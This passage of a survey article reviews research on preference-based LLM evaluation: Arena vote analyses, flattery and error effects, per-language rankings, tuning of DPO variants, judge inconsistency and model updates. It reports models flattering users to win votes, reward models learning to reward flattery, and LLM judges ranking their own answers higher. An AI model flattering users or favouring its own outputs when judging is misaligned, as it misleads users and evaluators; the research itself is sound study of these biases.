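They also wrote a list of three rules for each of two Chatbot Arena voters, one with nine votes and one with twelve. Each list helped to reproduce its own voter's choices but worked poorly for the other voter. With so few votes, the researchers couldn't hold any back for a test, so the lists may describe past choices without predicting future ones. They acknowledge this limit, and add that several different lists may fit the same votes equally well and that none of them need be what the voter had in mind.

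Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five collections. Of their own method's 50 leading features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the votes, compared with 28 of 50 for the older method, Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method missed Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers and for Markdown. Its rules tended to be broad ones about clarity and creativity, which are easier to apply to a new collection but less useful for finding a specific fault. In a regression on both sets of features, each set contributed predictors that the other lacked.

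### Explaining one model's wins over another

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for how a model's answers differ from its opponent's, which a 60% win rate doesn't show. A list of features that voters generally like doesn't show this either, because both models may have them. In the VibeCheck system, GPT-4o reads answers from two models and proposes ways in which they differ, such as a scale from formal to friendly. Two other language models then judge which answer in each pair is further along the scale. The system drops a scale if these judges seldom agree or if the scale doesn't separate the two models. It then tries to predict from the remaining scales which model wrote an answer and which answer won.

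The researchers applied it to Chatbot Arena votes on Llama 3 70B, which had done about as well there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus despite lower scores on traditional tests. Llama's answers contained more humor, formatting and examples than its opponents', and fewer remarks about ethics. All four differences were associated with winning, which could plausibly explain how a model with less knowledge did about as well in the votes.

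The scales correctly identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time, but which answer won only 61% of the time. A ready-made list of ten common scales predicted the winner just as well, so searching for new scales helped describe the models better but didn't help explain the votes. Repeated runs of the search can also produce different scales.

More seriously, the system can miss falsehoods. In one test, Dunlap and colleagues compared its findings with those of 200 people who had studied answers by GPT-3.5 and by human writers. It recovered most of the differences the people had noticed, such as GPT-3.5's formal tone and longer answers, but missed that GPT-3.5 may make up facts. Movva and colleagues left out questions with correct answers because the embeddings in their method probably have the same weakness.

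### Errors, flattery and admitting limits

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined how much voters care about errors, using a fixed list of 29 properties that included minor, moderate and severe errors. GPT-4 Turbo rated both answers in about 5,200 Chatbot Arena pairs on these properties. A regression then estimated how often human voters, and 32 language models acting as judges, would prefer an answer that did better on one property and equally well on all others.

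An answer with fewer severe errors had an estimated 63% chance of winning with human voters and 76% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. For moderate errors, the figures were 52% and 58%, and for minor errors, both were about 50%. The human voters were almost indifferent to moderate and minor errors. They disliked answers that admitted limits, especially in reply to unsafe requests. When a request expressed an opinion, supporting that opinion helped an answer win their votes more than any other property did.

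The gap between people and GPT-4 Turbo is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the model that decided what counted as an error. Its votes were partly being compared with its own labels, while a voter who rightly disagreed with it about an error would look careless. The researchers agreed with 85% of the error labels in a sample they checked, so some of the labels may be wrong.

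A fixed list misses anything its makers didn't think of, but it allows a direct comparison between people and judges. Li and colleagues also used one in an experiment. They told GPT-4 Turbo to write answers with the three properties that a given judge favored most for that kind of request, then compared them with its ordinary answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the win rate rose from 50% to 82%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it rose only to 51%, and with two of the researchers as judges on 80 prompts, it stayed at 50%.

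Instructions to aim for the three least-liked properties had a clearer effect on the better judges. The win rate fell to 22% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and to 35% when the researchers did. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers may already have had most of what these judges liked, leaving little to gain. Either way, adding more of a property associated with winning in old votes won't necessarily raise a strong model's win rate.

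### Rankings by type of request

A single ranking also hides which requests a model is good at. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 into 53 topic categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than a thousand were greetings like "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons even though the answers often hardly differed.

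The researchers then ranked the models within each category and calculated each ranking's rank correlation with the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for server and storage questions and for home maintenance, 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company choosing a data-processing model from the overall top 20 would have missed all three.

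Some of this variation is due to chance. Many models are nearly equal, and in a small category a few votes can change their order. The rankings also use plain win rates, so they depend on which opponents a model faced in that category. Chance is less likely to explain why three related models jumped at once, or why MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

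Voters' preferences also change with the type of request. Dunlap and colleagues found that responses with humor and expressive emotion were more likely to win on writing prompts and more likely to lose on science and programming prompts, where careful reasoning mattered most.

Math is one of the few subjects where votes can be checked against the truth. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to math problems with one definite solution and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two models agreed. In 23% of these pairs, only one answer was right, and voters picked it 74% of the time. (The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer.) In 67% of the pairs, both answers were right, and voters still picked a winner more than half the time. A model's win rate on math problems therefore depends heavily on how it explains its answers, although it does lose votes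 for its errors.

### Rankings by language

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, divided the same public collection by language and fitted separate Bradley–Terry ratings for every group with at least 50 votes. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last of 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. In the rankings for individual language families, the five best models overall were, on average, 5 to 14 places away from their overall rank.

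They conclude that the overall ranking mixes groups with consistent but conflicting preferences. Several of their figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

They calculate that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be paired with an opposite vote on the same two models. (Their abstract says "nearly two-thirds".) But if one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, 72 of the 100 votes cancel out by this definition. A 64 to 36 split is ordinary for two models of similar quality, even if every voter has the same tastes and some choose carelessly.

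The researchers also estimate, from a 50-point difference in ratings, that the top model on Arena's site would beat the 50th only 53% of the time. On the usual Elo scale, the probability is 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−50/400</sup>), or 57%. That is still a small advantage for a model ranked so much higher, but it is more than twice as far from 50% as the researchers' estimate.

A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner a sufficiently high chance of winning. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking at the same threshold. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five covers it, so two rankings that put a pair of models in opposite orders, each with near certainty, would cover every vote between them even if people had voted by tossing coins. One of the sets of five combines rankings for Thai, Dutch creative requests, Japanese math, Arabic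 programming and Romanian requests for specialist knowledge, which is hard to interpret as five types of voter.

Small groups add to the problem, because fifty votes can't reliably rank 52 models and ratings fitted to so few votes tend to be extreme. The researchers also scored each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. But random groups of votes gave less extreme ratings than language groups, which supports a real effect of language if the random groups were equally small.

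Rankings quite likely differ between languages, if only because models differ in how well they handle each one. A model may rank low in Arabic because its Arabic is poor, even if Arabic speakers' tastes are not unusual. Whether the cause is ability or taste, Arabic speakers can't learn from the overall ranking how well the model would serve them. Measuring the size of the effect would require using rankings to predict new votes in each language.

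### Who the voters are

Arena's public data don't include voters' age, country or outlook, so analysts have to use other datasets to find out who prefers what. Community Alignment identifies its annotators by number, which allowed Movva and colleagues to estimate each person's preferences separately. Annotators disagreed most about layout. Overall, answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a predicted win rate 48 points lower, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, so a developer who follows the average will give these people lists they don't want.

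Findeis and colleagues looked at two groups of PRISM annotators, defined by birthplace, whose views of particular models differed from the average. The rules they derived suggest that one group liked Mistral 7B for its short answers, while the other wanted more detail than it got from Llama 2 7B. These explanations rest on only 30 and 80 pairs, so they are best treated as hypotheses.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, the largest study with known voters, found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of how people judged the models. It analyzes 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, part of a data set from 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Through June 2026, participants talked with two anonymous models and compared them on four dimensions, such as task performance and trust, before choosing an overall winner. Prolific recruits people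 for paid research and sells the data they produce, so it has a commercial interest in the value of human judgment.

Small differences between individuals can still change the rankings. Some models ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other, because many mid-ranked models are almost equal and a slight difference in preferences across thousands of voters is enough to reorder them.

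In about 17% of votes, the participant preferred one model overall but the other model on at least one dimension. These participants were somewhat less keen to use the winner again (4.27 on a five-point scale) than those who found the winner better on almost every dimension (4.52). A win rate gives both kinds of vote the same weight.

### Substance and flattery

Prolific also presents the best evidence that voters have better judgment than the studies of Arena suggest. It compared substance wins, in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, with surface wins, in which the less effective answer won and was longer or more flattering. Substance wins were 2.49 times as common, with a margin of error of about 0.1, and longer answers had no advantage.

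This weighs against the findings on Chatbot Arena. Prolific recruits participants from the general population, and they hold whole conversations on subjects that matter to them, whereas anyone can vote on Arena. But most votes are neither substance wins nor surface wins. Surface wins rose from 6.6% of votes in mid-2025 to nearly 9% in 2026, while the lead of substance wins over them shrank from about 10 percentage points to about 6. These figures imply that substance wins made up roughly 15 to 17% of votes, so the two kinds together cover only about a quarter, and that substance wins have recently outnumbered surface wins by less than 2 to 1. As models become more alike in substance, surface features decide more of the comparisons.

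A language model scored how effective and how flattering the answers were, so the ratio also depends on that model's judgment. Prolific's best predictors identified the winner only 66% of the time, so much about the votes remains unexplained. Prolific hasn't yet tested whether the same people would vote the same way twice, which would show how much of the unexplained part is noise.

Flattery did help answers win. In the pooled votes, an answer that was one standard deviation more flattering had 1.33 times the odds of winning, which turns an even contest into a 57% chance. After adjusting for each model's general strength, Prolific found that flattery multiplied the odds by only 1.12, for a 53% chance. The same increase in substance multiplied them by 1.28, for a 56% chance. A reward model trained on the pooled votes without this adjustment could therefore learn a reward for flattery more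 than twice as large as flattery's real effect.

The pooled figure is higher than the adjusted one, which suggests that, on this measure, the models that win more often also flatter more. Prolific instead attributes the difference to weak models that happen to flatter. But if weak models flattered most, flattery would often accompany a loss, and the pooled figure would be lower than the adjusted one. The claim that the best models avoid flattery depends on which explanation is right, although the adjusted effect does not.

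Finally, Prolific recalculated its ranking without the influence of length, flattery and unfounded confidence. The new ranking was almost the same as the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.99, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth place to tenth. This strongly supports using the ordinary win rate if the only question is which model is better overall. But win rates don't reveal a change that all models share. If every developer trained on the same votes and every model became more flattering by the same amount, their win rates against each other would stay the same.

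## Reproductions and meta-analyses of preference evaluations

A win rate can mislead readers if it is unreliable, meaning that repeating the comparison gives a different number. A reliable win rate can also mislead them, because it doesn't show what the model does differently. Re-runs can detect only the first problem, so a gain that appears in every re-run may still come from the model's use of bullet points.

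The meaning of a failed replication depends on what the researchers changed. If a gain disappears when they repeat the same comparison, it was noise and isn't evidence that the model's behavior changed. If it disappears only with a new judge, the answers may well have changed, and the judges disagree about whether they improved. For example, Qu and colleagues saw a model's Arena-Hard score drop after DPO when GPT-4.1 was the judge. That drop would be hard to explain if the model's answers had stayed the same.

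### Eight training methods with equal tuning

A new training method's reported advantage depends partly on how well its developers tuned the older methods they compared it with. DPO's main settings are the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and *β*, which controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) tried many combinations on models of several sizes and found that DPO's results depend strongly on both. The settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs often didn't give the best test results, so Mahadik recommends tuning for each model, dataset and test. If researchers do this for their own method but copy DPO's settings from an older paper, the gain they report may come from the tuning.

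In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods the same way. They tried at least six values of *β* and four learning rates for each method, or at least 24 combinations, and reported the best result. In one test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters summarized 500 Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with those in the dataset. In another, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered the Arena-Hard prompts after training on UltraChat and UltraFeedback.

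| Method | How it uses a pair of answers | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | Not at all | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | Compares the two | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Compares the two | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Compares the two | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Compares the two | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Treats each separately | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Treats each separately | 91.8% | 15.1% |
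| Cal-DPO | Treats each separately | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Treats each separately | 87.2% | 13.5% |

None of the seven alternatives clearly beat DPO. On summaries, the largest lead was 1.4 points, or seven posts out of 500. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led by 2.5 points, but the margin of error for that difference is about 2.6 points or slightly less, so it's unclear whether the lead is real. Gorbatovski and colleagues write that the advantages in earlier papers "often disappear" after tuning, but they don't report how many published gains shrank or by how much.

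Changes in setup had much larger effects than most of the gaps between methods. ORPO and ASFT normally combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and have no *β*. Trained this way, ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval, well below DPO's 23.4%. Feuer and colleagues had also found ORPO well below DPO. Giving ORPO a separate fine-tuning stage raised its win rate to 24.1%. Adding and tuning *β* raised its score by another 3.5 points in a second setup, as much as Qu and colleagues gained with their new method. On summaries, adding and tuning *β* raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points.

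One difference did remain on Arena-Hard, where all four methods that compare the two answers scored higher than all four that treat each answer separately. If the distinction didn't matter, this would happen in only one of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, a model from another developer, though not clearly with the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The result looks reliable, but the win rates don't show what the better-scoring models did differently in their answers.

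As with Feuer and colleagues' scores, the margins of error don't include variation between training runs, such as the effect of changing the random seed, which determines details like the order of the examples.

### Why automatic tests struggle with close models

AlpacaEval's high correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking comes from comparing models of very different quality, but a methods paper usually compares models that are nearly equal. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) report in *The Progress Illusion* that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization rely on AlpacaEval alone. They therefore checked how well automatic tests agree with Arena when two models have similar scores.

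They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which looks at every pair of models. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A *τ* of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on (1 + *τ*)/2 of the pairs. Converted in this way, the results look like this:

| Test | All pairs of models | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 points apart | Less than 2 points apart |
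|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 93% | 87% | 76% | 60% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | 91% | 88% | 81% | 66% |
| Arena-Hard | 89% | 74% | 66% | 60% |

Xu, Gaur and colleagues estimate that the typical improvement in recent papers is about two points on these tests. When two models are that close, length-controlled AlpacaEval agrees with Arena's voters on only three pairs in five, compared with one in two by chance. Length control improves agreement across all models but seems to reduce it among close ones, which are the models researchers most often use it to compare. The evidence for this is limited because few pairs of models are so close.

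Sampling error is part of the explanation. The length-controlled win rates of Gorbatovski and colleagues' larger Llama models had standard errors of about 0.8 points. The 95% margin for the difference between two such scores is about 2.2 points (1.96 × √2 × 0.8), so the choice of prompts alone could produce a lead of two points. More prompts would reduce this error but not the judge's biases, which can stay just as large while the real difference between the models shrinks.

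Arena may also rank two nearly equal models in the wrong order, and *The Progress Illusion* counts disagreements on such pairs against the automatic test. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by dropping every pair whose confidence intervals on Arena overlapped. Agreement on the remaining close pairs still fell sharply. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, *τ* dropped by 0.25 for models within about 40 rating points of each other. At a gap of 40 points, the stronger model wins about 56% of votes. The automatic test often put these models in the wrong order even though Arena had enough votes to separate them.

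Both studies took their models from public leaderboards and identified close pairs by their similar scores or ratings. Two versions of one model, before and after a round of training, probably behave more alike than those pairs do, so some of the judge's biases may cancel out. Testing this would require human votes on the models that methods papers compare, and those papers rarely collect any.

### How A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A

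The choice of reference model can also decide which model comes out on top. Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C on 900 prompts and ranks their answers as follows:

| Prompts | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 factual questions | A | B | C |
| 300 requests for stories | B | C | A |
| 300 programming tasks | C | A | B |

A beats B on the factual and programming prompts, which is 600 out of 900, or 67%. B beats C on the factual questions and stories, also 67%. But C beats A on stories and programming, again 67%. Preferences that run in a circle like this are *non-transitive*. The ranking then depends entirely on the reference model:

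| Reference model | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 67% | C, A, B |
| B | 67% | 50% | 33% | A, B, C |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% | B, C, A |

A re-run of this invented example with the same answers and judge would reproduce every number exactly. C has the highest win rate against A, but that does not make it the best model. Category win rates would show that each model is best at something different.

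The judge in the example ranks the answers to each prompt consistently, but actual judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A on the same prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this on AlpacaEval's prompts by having GPT-4 Turbo compare three models' answers in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Its preferences were circular on 4.0% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when all three were close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% regardless of the gap.

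A judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its position explains some circular preferences, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But GPT-4 Turbo also had circular preferences on prompts where swapping the positions didn't change any of its choices. It may weigh different qualities in different pairs, for example accuracy when one answer contains an obvious error and style when neither does. Letting the judge declare ties made circular preferences more common, as did having it reason step by step before deciding.

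Over whole sets of prompts, these contradictions mostly averaged out. Among 20 models, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates when the judge saw both orders, but they did find milder inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, so they should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

Small inconsistencies can reorder models that are nearly equal. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, only four models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave a ranking closer to Arena's, with *τ* rising from 0.82 to 0.86. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so about four more pairs matched Arena's order, a small improvement for 19 times as many comparisons per model. A version that compares each model with only about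 five opponents of similar strength did almost as well.

AlpacaEval's standard reference model may be a particularly poor choice for comparing weaker models. Xu, Gaur and colleagues used 55,000 human votes from Arena to rank models by their win rate against a single opponent, trying ten opponents in turn. The ranking based on AlpacaEval's reference, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, matched Arena's full ranking least well, even though that model had the most votes. This is probably because a very strong opponent beats most weaker models nearly every time, so their win rates against it differ little.

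But changing the reference model doesn't solve the problem of closely matched models. The researchers repeated AlpacaEval with 20 reference models of all strengths, and for models less than two points apart, the average *τ* in each strength group was between −0.01 and 0.14.

### Changing the judge or its instructions

Gao and colleagues varied four parts of an automatic test: the prompts, the judge, the type of verdict and the method of combining verdicts. They had 12 judges rank 18 models, then calculated each ranking's rank correlation with Arena's. When judges chose between two answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.49 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and −0.13 for Llama 2 7B. Arena-Hard's prompts gave higher correlations for all four.

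Gao and colleagues found that judges' correlations fell when they rated how much better an answer was, on a five-point scale like Arena-Hard's, instead of just picking a winner. On AlpacaEval's prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.66. The models' answers were the same in both cases, so the finer scale mostly added error. When the judge only picked a winner, the choice between Bradley–Terry and plain win rates made no difference to the correlations.

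*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checks individual verdicts instead of rankings. It combined 25 open models with 15 sets of instructions for judges and measured how often each combination picked the answer that people had chosen, on four datasets. It also tested some commercial models, including GPT-4o. On a dataset of deliberately tricky pairs, GPT-4o chose correctly 84.5% of the time with short, simple instructions and 70.2% with AlpacaEval's instructions. Its average over all four datasets fell less, from 85.7% to 81.1%.

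Giving judges more elaborate instructions usually didn't help. One version has the judge assess each aspect of quality in a separate step before deciding. Averaged over the 25 open models, that version did best on ordinary requests but reached only 42% on the tricky pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The ranking of judges also differed between datasets, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.94.

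Gao and colleagues found that the judges most accurate on single pairs weren't always the best at ranking models. This makes sense because random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts, while a judge that errs less often but always in favor of the same model will rank that model too high.

### Winners between answers with equal scores

A judge can score each answer separately instead of choosing between two. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the two approaches on 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each chose a winner 50 times per question and scored each answer from 1 to 10, also 50 times.

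The two answers to each question received almost equal scores, with an average gap of 0.19 points from one judge and 0.36 from the other, yet both judges usually picked a winner. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict on the same question. The two judges disagreed about the winner in about a quarter of cases. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the usual winner in 5 of 20 cases.

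Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice creates differences that don't exist. Another possible explanation is that the answers' scores, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, were so close to the maximum that they left little room to express a difference. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with their counseling replies.

The repeated verdicts help decide between the two explanations. If a judge had no preference, its verdicts would split about evenly. But on about half the questions, no more than 4–6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, and on roughly a third, none did. On these questions, the judge had a stable preference that its scores didn't show, although the preference could be for something trivial. On eight of the 29 questions, more than 20% of verdicts differed from the most common one, so a single verdict on those questions is weak evidence.

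Yagubyan also warns that a 100-question test would contain about 14 wrong outcomes per run. Errors in favor of one model offset errors in favor of the other, so 14 wrong outcomes don't necessarily shift the win rate by 14 points. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 verdicts had an independent 13.6% chance of departing from the usual one, the win rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most √(0.136 × 0.864 / 805), or 1.2 points. This is enough to obscure a two-point gain but not a ten-point one. AlpacaEval 2.0 avoids some of this noise by using the judge's probability instead of a single verdict. In Yagubyan's experiment, removing the deliberate randomness from the judges' output reduced departures to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

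The study is small, and both judges are older models from one company. GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer labeled A on 21 of 29 questions, and Yagubyan presents this as a preference for whichever answer comes first. But GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, so it may have been favoring its own writing.

### Judges that rank their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with eight newer models. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them.

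A model's win rate in its own ranking can't show whether it favors itself, because its answers may be the best. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. They took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote the answer. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges did.

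The ranks also convert into win rates. An answer in position *r* out of eight beats 8 − *r* of its seven competitors, so moving up one position raises its win rate by 1/7, or 14.3 percentage points. The third column below comes from this conversion.

| Model | Win rate when it judges itself | Win rate when the other seven judge it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | 42.0 |
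| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 13.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% | 10.4 |

If GPT-5.6 Sol were the only judge, it would seem to beat nearly every other model, but the other judges place it near the middle. Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate in its own ranking, and the other judges' verdicts support most of that rate. Qwen's 30.2% win rate looks modest but still contains a clear bias. All these win rates could be stable from one run to the next, so repeating the test with the same judge wouldn't reveal the bias.

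The favoritism didn't depend on knowing which model wrote each answer. When the researchers showed the models' names, it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions. Removing the scoring criteria made no clear difference. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or to kinds of evidence they also prefer to use. If so, training a model on answers from the judge's own family could also raise that model's win rate, though Ansari and colleagues didn't test this.

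The comparison shows that judges disagree about their own answers, but it doesn't show which judges are right. The other seven judges are also language models, and they share at least one leaning, toward longer answers. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher on average. A review by physicians could establish which judges are right on these medical questions, but it was still incomplete.

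### Repeating human evaluations

Human judgments can also change when someone collects them again. In the ReproHum project, more than 20 laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a study in which people ranked three explanations of a fact-check by how well each covered the important points. With 40 sets of explanations, the repeat produced slightly different numbers but led to the same main conclusions.

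Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce the results of a study comparing how fluently a language model and several alternatives continued a text. Their participants were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one of the responses. The team had little information about the first study and no access to its participants or their individual answers, so they couldn't tell whether the first result was due to chance or whether different people, working under slightly different conditions, had judged the texts differently.

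## Released models before and after an update

When a company updates a commercial model, outsiders can't see what changed in the training, but they can send the same requests to the old and new versions. Companies retire old models, so customers whose software depends on one often have to switch to its successor. They can't tell much from an average score about whether the requests they care about will still work.

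### Asking each question fifty times

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compares the OpenAI models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu and Wu took 900 items from public tests: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad math problems and 300 requests with exact instructions that a program can check. In July and August 2026, they sent each item to each model 50 times with identical settings, producing 135,000 answers.

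They repeated each item because a model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. With 50 answers per model, they could look for item-level regressions, meaning items on which the new model is reliably worse than the old one, whatever the average did. An item counted as reliably better or worse if it passed three checks:

1. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both models were equally good at the item. If the old model is right 40 times out of 50 and the new one 25 times, this probability (the *p*-value) is about 0.3%.
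2. Among hundreds of items, a few will have small *p*-values by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × *k*/*m*, where *k* is its position and *m* the number of items. Every item up to that point passes. For the 60th of 500 questions, for example, the limit is 0.6%. The aim is that false alarms make up no more than about 5% of the items that pass.
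3. The share of correct answers must differ by at least 20 percentage points.

Xu and Wu then measured how many items would count as changed by chance alone. For each item, they pooled the two models' 100 answers, split them at random into two groups of 50, and ran the whole procedure as if each group came from a different model. They repeated this 1,000 times for each comparison. In at least 95% of these runs, no item counted as changed.

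### Gains and losses in all nine comparisons

| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Math | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Math | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
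| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Math | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Some items improved and others got worse in every comparison. The largest gain, 7.3 points in math, came with 17 problems on which GPT-5.5 was reliably better and six on which it was reliably worse. The exact count depends on the threshold: with a minimum change of 25 points instead of 20, the six become three. But all nine comparisons still contain regressions at that threshold. (They are not nine independent results, because they involve only three models.)

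These are accuracy scores, not win rates. No judge compared the models' answers, so the study doesn't show which model people would prefer. It does show that an average can rise while a new model gets reliably worse at particular requests. The same could happen with a win rate, because it is also an average.

Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points between GPT-5.4 and Sol, but the gain shrank as the questions got harder. It was 8.4 points on the easy knowledge questions, 2.7 on the medium ones and 0.1 on the hard ones. Someone who needs help with hard questions would have gained almost nothing from the update.

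A customer who tests each question only once would miss many of the regressions. When Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each model and question, only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions across the nine comparisons showed up as a change from a right answer to a wrong one. Another 88 such changes appeared on questions where performance had not reliably declined.

The percentages in the table are probably higher than they would be for everyday requests, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that the models sometimes get right and sometimes wrong. They rejected several well-known tests that had too few such items. They also studied only one company's models.

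### Wrong answers and wrong formats

The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points between GPT-5.5 and Sol, from 64.6% to 60.7%. Under the test's looser scoring rule, which removes certain surface formatting before checking the answer again, the score fell by only 0.04 points.

Almost all of the net increase in failures came from formatting. Of 15,000 answers from each model, the number that failed only because of their format rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that failed under both rules rose only from 4,528 to 4,534. For a program that reads the answers automatically, an answer it can't read is as useless as a wrong one, but a person reading the same answers might not notice any difference. Xu and Wu classified individual items only under the strict rule, so the average under the looser rule could still hide gains and losses that cancel out.

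Token usage also changed unevenly. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said in July 2026 that the team had looked at average and median usage before releasing Sol and had missed cases in which usage was much higher. In Xu and Wu's data, for example, the median number of tokens per request on the instruction-following test rose by 13% between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but the 95th percentile, which only the longest 5% of requests exceed, rose by 68%. On the knowledge questions, the longest requests became shorter.

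### Unwanted advice in emotional-support conversations

Xu and Wu could check answers against a key, but many behaviors have no correct answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, studied how models respond to people who need emotional support. In one scenario, a man's partner has had a miscarriage. Everyone asks how she is doing, and he sits alone in his truck because he doesn't know what to do with his own grief. He wants someone to acknowledge that grief, not suggest strategies.

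GPT-5.5 played the person in need over three turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the tested model's replies from 1 to 10 on each of nine aspects. One aspect was restraint in giving advice. A model scores 1 if it offers solutions to someone who is clearly just venting. It scores high if it holds back advice nobody asked for, or offers it gently after properly acknowledging the person's feelings.

Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17) across 26 scenarios that both models completed. The average of all nine aspects fell by only 0.32, mostly because a 2.44-point drop on one of nine aspects lowers the average by just 0.27 if the others don't change. GPT-5 also improved on some aspects, such as recalling what the person had said earlier. In the paper's table of leading models, GPT-5's overall average is higher than GPT-4.1's,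 at about 8.3 compared with 8.0.

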